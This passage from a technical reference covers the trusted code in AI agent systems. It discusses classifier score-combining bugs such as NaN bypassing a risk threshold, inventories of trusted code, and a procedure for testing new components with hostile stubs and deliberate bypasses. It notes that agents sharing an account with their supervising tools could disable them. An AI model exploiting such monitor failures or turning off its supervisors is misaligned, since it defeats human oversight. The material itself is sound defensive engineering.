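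The code that combines the scores is trusted, and even taking a maximum can go wrong. NaN ("not a number") is a special value for results such as zero divided by zero, and the comparison `nan >= 0.6` is always false. In Python, `max(nan, 0.9)` returns NaN. If the ring blocks an action only when the maximum is at least 0.6, a classifier that returns NaN would let through an action with a risk of 0.9. The ring has to reject NaN before it calculates the maximum.

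The classifiers are in the TCB for availability, like a model that can veto payments. This could also become a safety problem, because people's actions in Antahkarana go through the ring too, and a faulty classifier might prevent an administrator from repairing something. The supervisor's stop command should not depend on the classifiers.

Developers can also bring the classifiers into the TCB for safety by coming to rely on them. If they raise the limit from 0.6 to 0.8 because the classifiers seem to catch the worst requests, an action with a score of 0.7 now goes ahead unless a classifier flags it. A classifier that fails to flag an action can then let harm through, although neither its code nor the formula has changed.

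### Inventories of trusted code

A list of everything trusted, kept with the code, would make this kind of growth visible. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) gives such a list for Lara, a language in which AI agents and researchers state scientific claims with their evidence. Lara's checker works out whether the stated evidence still supports each claim after objections. The list has nine trusted components, including the parser, the code that compares statements and the code that reports errors. Every adapter for an outside proof system counts as trusted, so adding one lengthens the list even if the rest of the checker stays the same. The paper lists trusted inputs, such as the policy, separately.

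An inventory is more useful if a program enforces it. In Philipp's project, every piece of software has a manifest that lists the parsers, unproved assumptions and output routines it trusts, with the reason for trusting each. A tool searches the code for unproved assumptions and stops the process if they differ from those in the manifest. The tool is itself trusted, and it was one of the tools that missed some of the deliberate faults.

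Libraries can contain more code than the project that uses them. The inventory for *MicroHasTEE* (2026), a Haskell system for small Arm processors, includes 2,068 lines of Haskell and 340 of C written for the project, plus 13,258 lines from the basic Haskell libraries. The compiler, linker and C library are also trusted, but the inventory lists them without line counts. *safeL4* (2026) describes a Rust microkernel with 11,688 lines of source code, and also measures the code in the finished program. By that measure, Rust's libraries make up a large fraction of the trusted code in operating systems written in Rust. An inventory that covers only the project's own files would not show an update to any of these libraries.

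### A procedure for testing a new component

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis of methods from several projects, none of which uses the whole procedure. It starts with a stated property P and exact versions of the core and the new component.

1. Compare the inventories of trusted code before and after the addition.
2. Replace the component with a hostile stub, a small program with the same interface that tries to break P.
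3. Compare the permissions that every component can reach, before and after.
4. Add a deliberate bypass to a disposable copy of the system, and confirm that the expected test fails.
5. Repeat the procedure after every update.

**The inventory.** Each entry needs a content hash as well as a name. If I₀ and I₁ are the old and new inventories, a reviewer has to examine

> I₁ \ I₀,

which contains every entry that is new or has changed. If this set is not empty, the component may still be harmless, but the claim that it adds nothing to the TCB needs an explanation for each entry.

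The **hostile stub** should do what a careful attacker would try first, such as asking for another user's data, misreporting which resource it will use, sending malformed or enormous replies, and not replying at all. If P fails, the component is in the TCB for P. If P holds, that alone doesn't show the component is outside the TCB, because the working test requires P to hold for every program that could take the component's place, and the stub is only one of them. The evaluator also has to name the boundary that stopped the stub and explain why it would stop the other programs too.

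**Reachable permissions.** A list of the tools that an agent can see is a useful start. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway between agents and business applications that calculates this list from the current permissions. For an agent a,

> visible(a) = {t : a holds every permission that t requires, and the policy allows t}.

A release test can calculate this set for the old and new versions and stop the release if the new version adds an unapproved tool. OpenPort's release checks are meant to reduce the risk that a new version silently gives agents more authority. They combine ordinary tests with a check of required functions and scans for leaked secrets. Version 0.1.0 passed all 20 unit tests, and 80 malformed requests caused no server errors. But these checks mostly confirm that required functions and restrictions are present, so an extra tool could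 probably pass unnoticed. Zhu and colleagues also state that some requirements, including a complete audit log, did not yet have full tests.

A component can have more authority than its visible tools suggest. To find that authority, the evaluator starts with the component's direct permissions, adds whatever those allow it to obtain, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Suppose the calendar connector is allowed to write to a folder named `calendar`, and a new version of the core starts reading its settings from that folder. The connector's code and direct permission are the same as before, but it can now change the core's settings. The comparison therefore has to include the old components as well as the new one.

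Components that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. Liu and colleagues therefore require authorisation for the whole path that a task will use, including its data, effects and identities. Twenty components have 1,048,555 possible combinations of two or more, too many to test one by one. The evaluator can instead treat all components that exchange data as one component and combine their permissions. This overestimates the danger, but it covers combinations that nobody thought to test.

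**The deliberate bypass.** This step applies the broken-model tests to the real code. For the import tool, the evaluator would add a direct call to the calendar company and predict which test will fail. If none fails, the suite cannot detect that kind of second path, and its earlier passes are little evidence that no such path exists. Removing one check at a time gives similar information if the suite contains inputs that each check should reject. When He and Liu removed Lara's check for unanswered mandatory questions, the checker wrongly accepted exactly the 18 test programs with that fault. Without the search for undeclared conflicts, it wrongly accepted a different five. HCP's main benchmark was less sensitive, since removing several checks left its scores unchanged.

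As with skills, each new version of a capability needs a new test, and so does any change to the libraries, default permissions or sandbox. Philipp's project now blocks a change to one of its checkers unless a validation report exists for that exact version. Before that, validation depended on the agents following instructions to run it. The agents also worked under the same user account as the tools that supervised them, so a determined agent could have disabled those tools. It is safer to keep the inventory, tests and approval of results under an account the agent cannot use.

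The table applies the first three steps to four possible additions, using invented arrangements. The property is that no payment takes place without a matching token.

| Addition | Change to the inventory | What a hostile stub can do | New permissions within reach | Result for this property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A risk classifier in a sandbox, using existing code to combine scores | None | Block payments, but not cause one | None | Outside the TCB |
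| A signature check in the ring's process | The card reader and its library | Issue a token for any payment | The key that creates tokens | Inside |
| A payment effector that holds the bank password | The effector | Pay without a token | The bank account | Inside |
| A payment effector in a sandbox, with a proxy that holds the password and checks tokens | The proxy | Send requests, which the proxy refuses without a token | Only payments that the ring has allowed | Effector outside, proxy inside |

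The last two rows offer the user the same function. If the proxy can check tokens for other kinds of payment without new code, later payment effectors add nothing to the TCB for this property. The proxy must compare the amount and payee with those in the token, or a hostile effector could use a valid token for a small bill to make a large payment to someone else.
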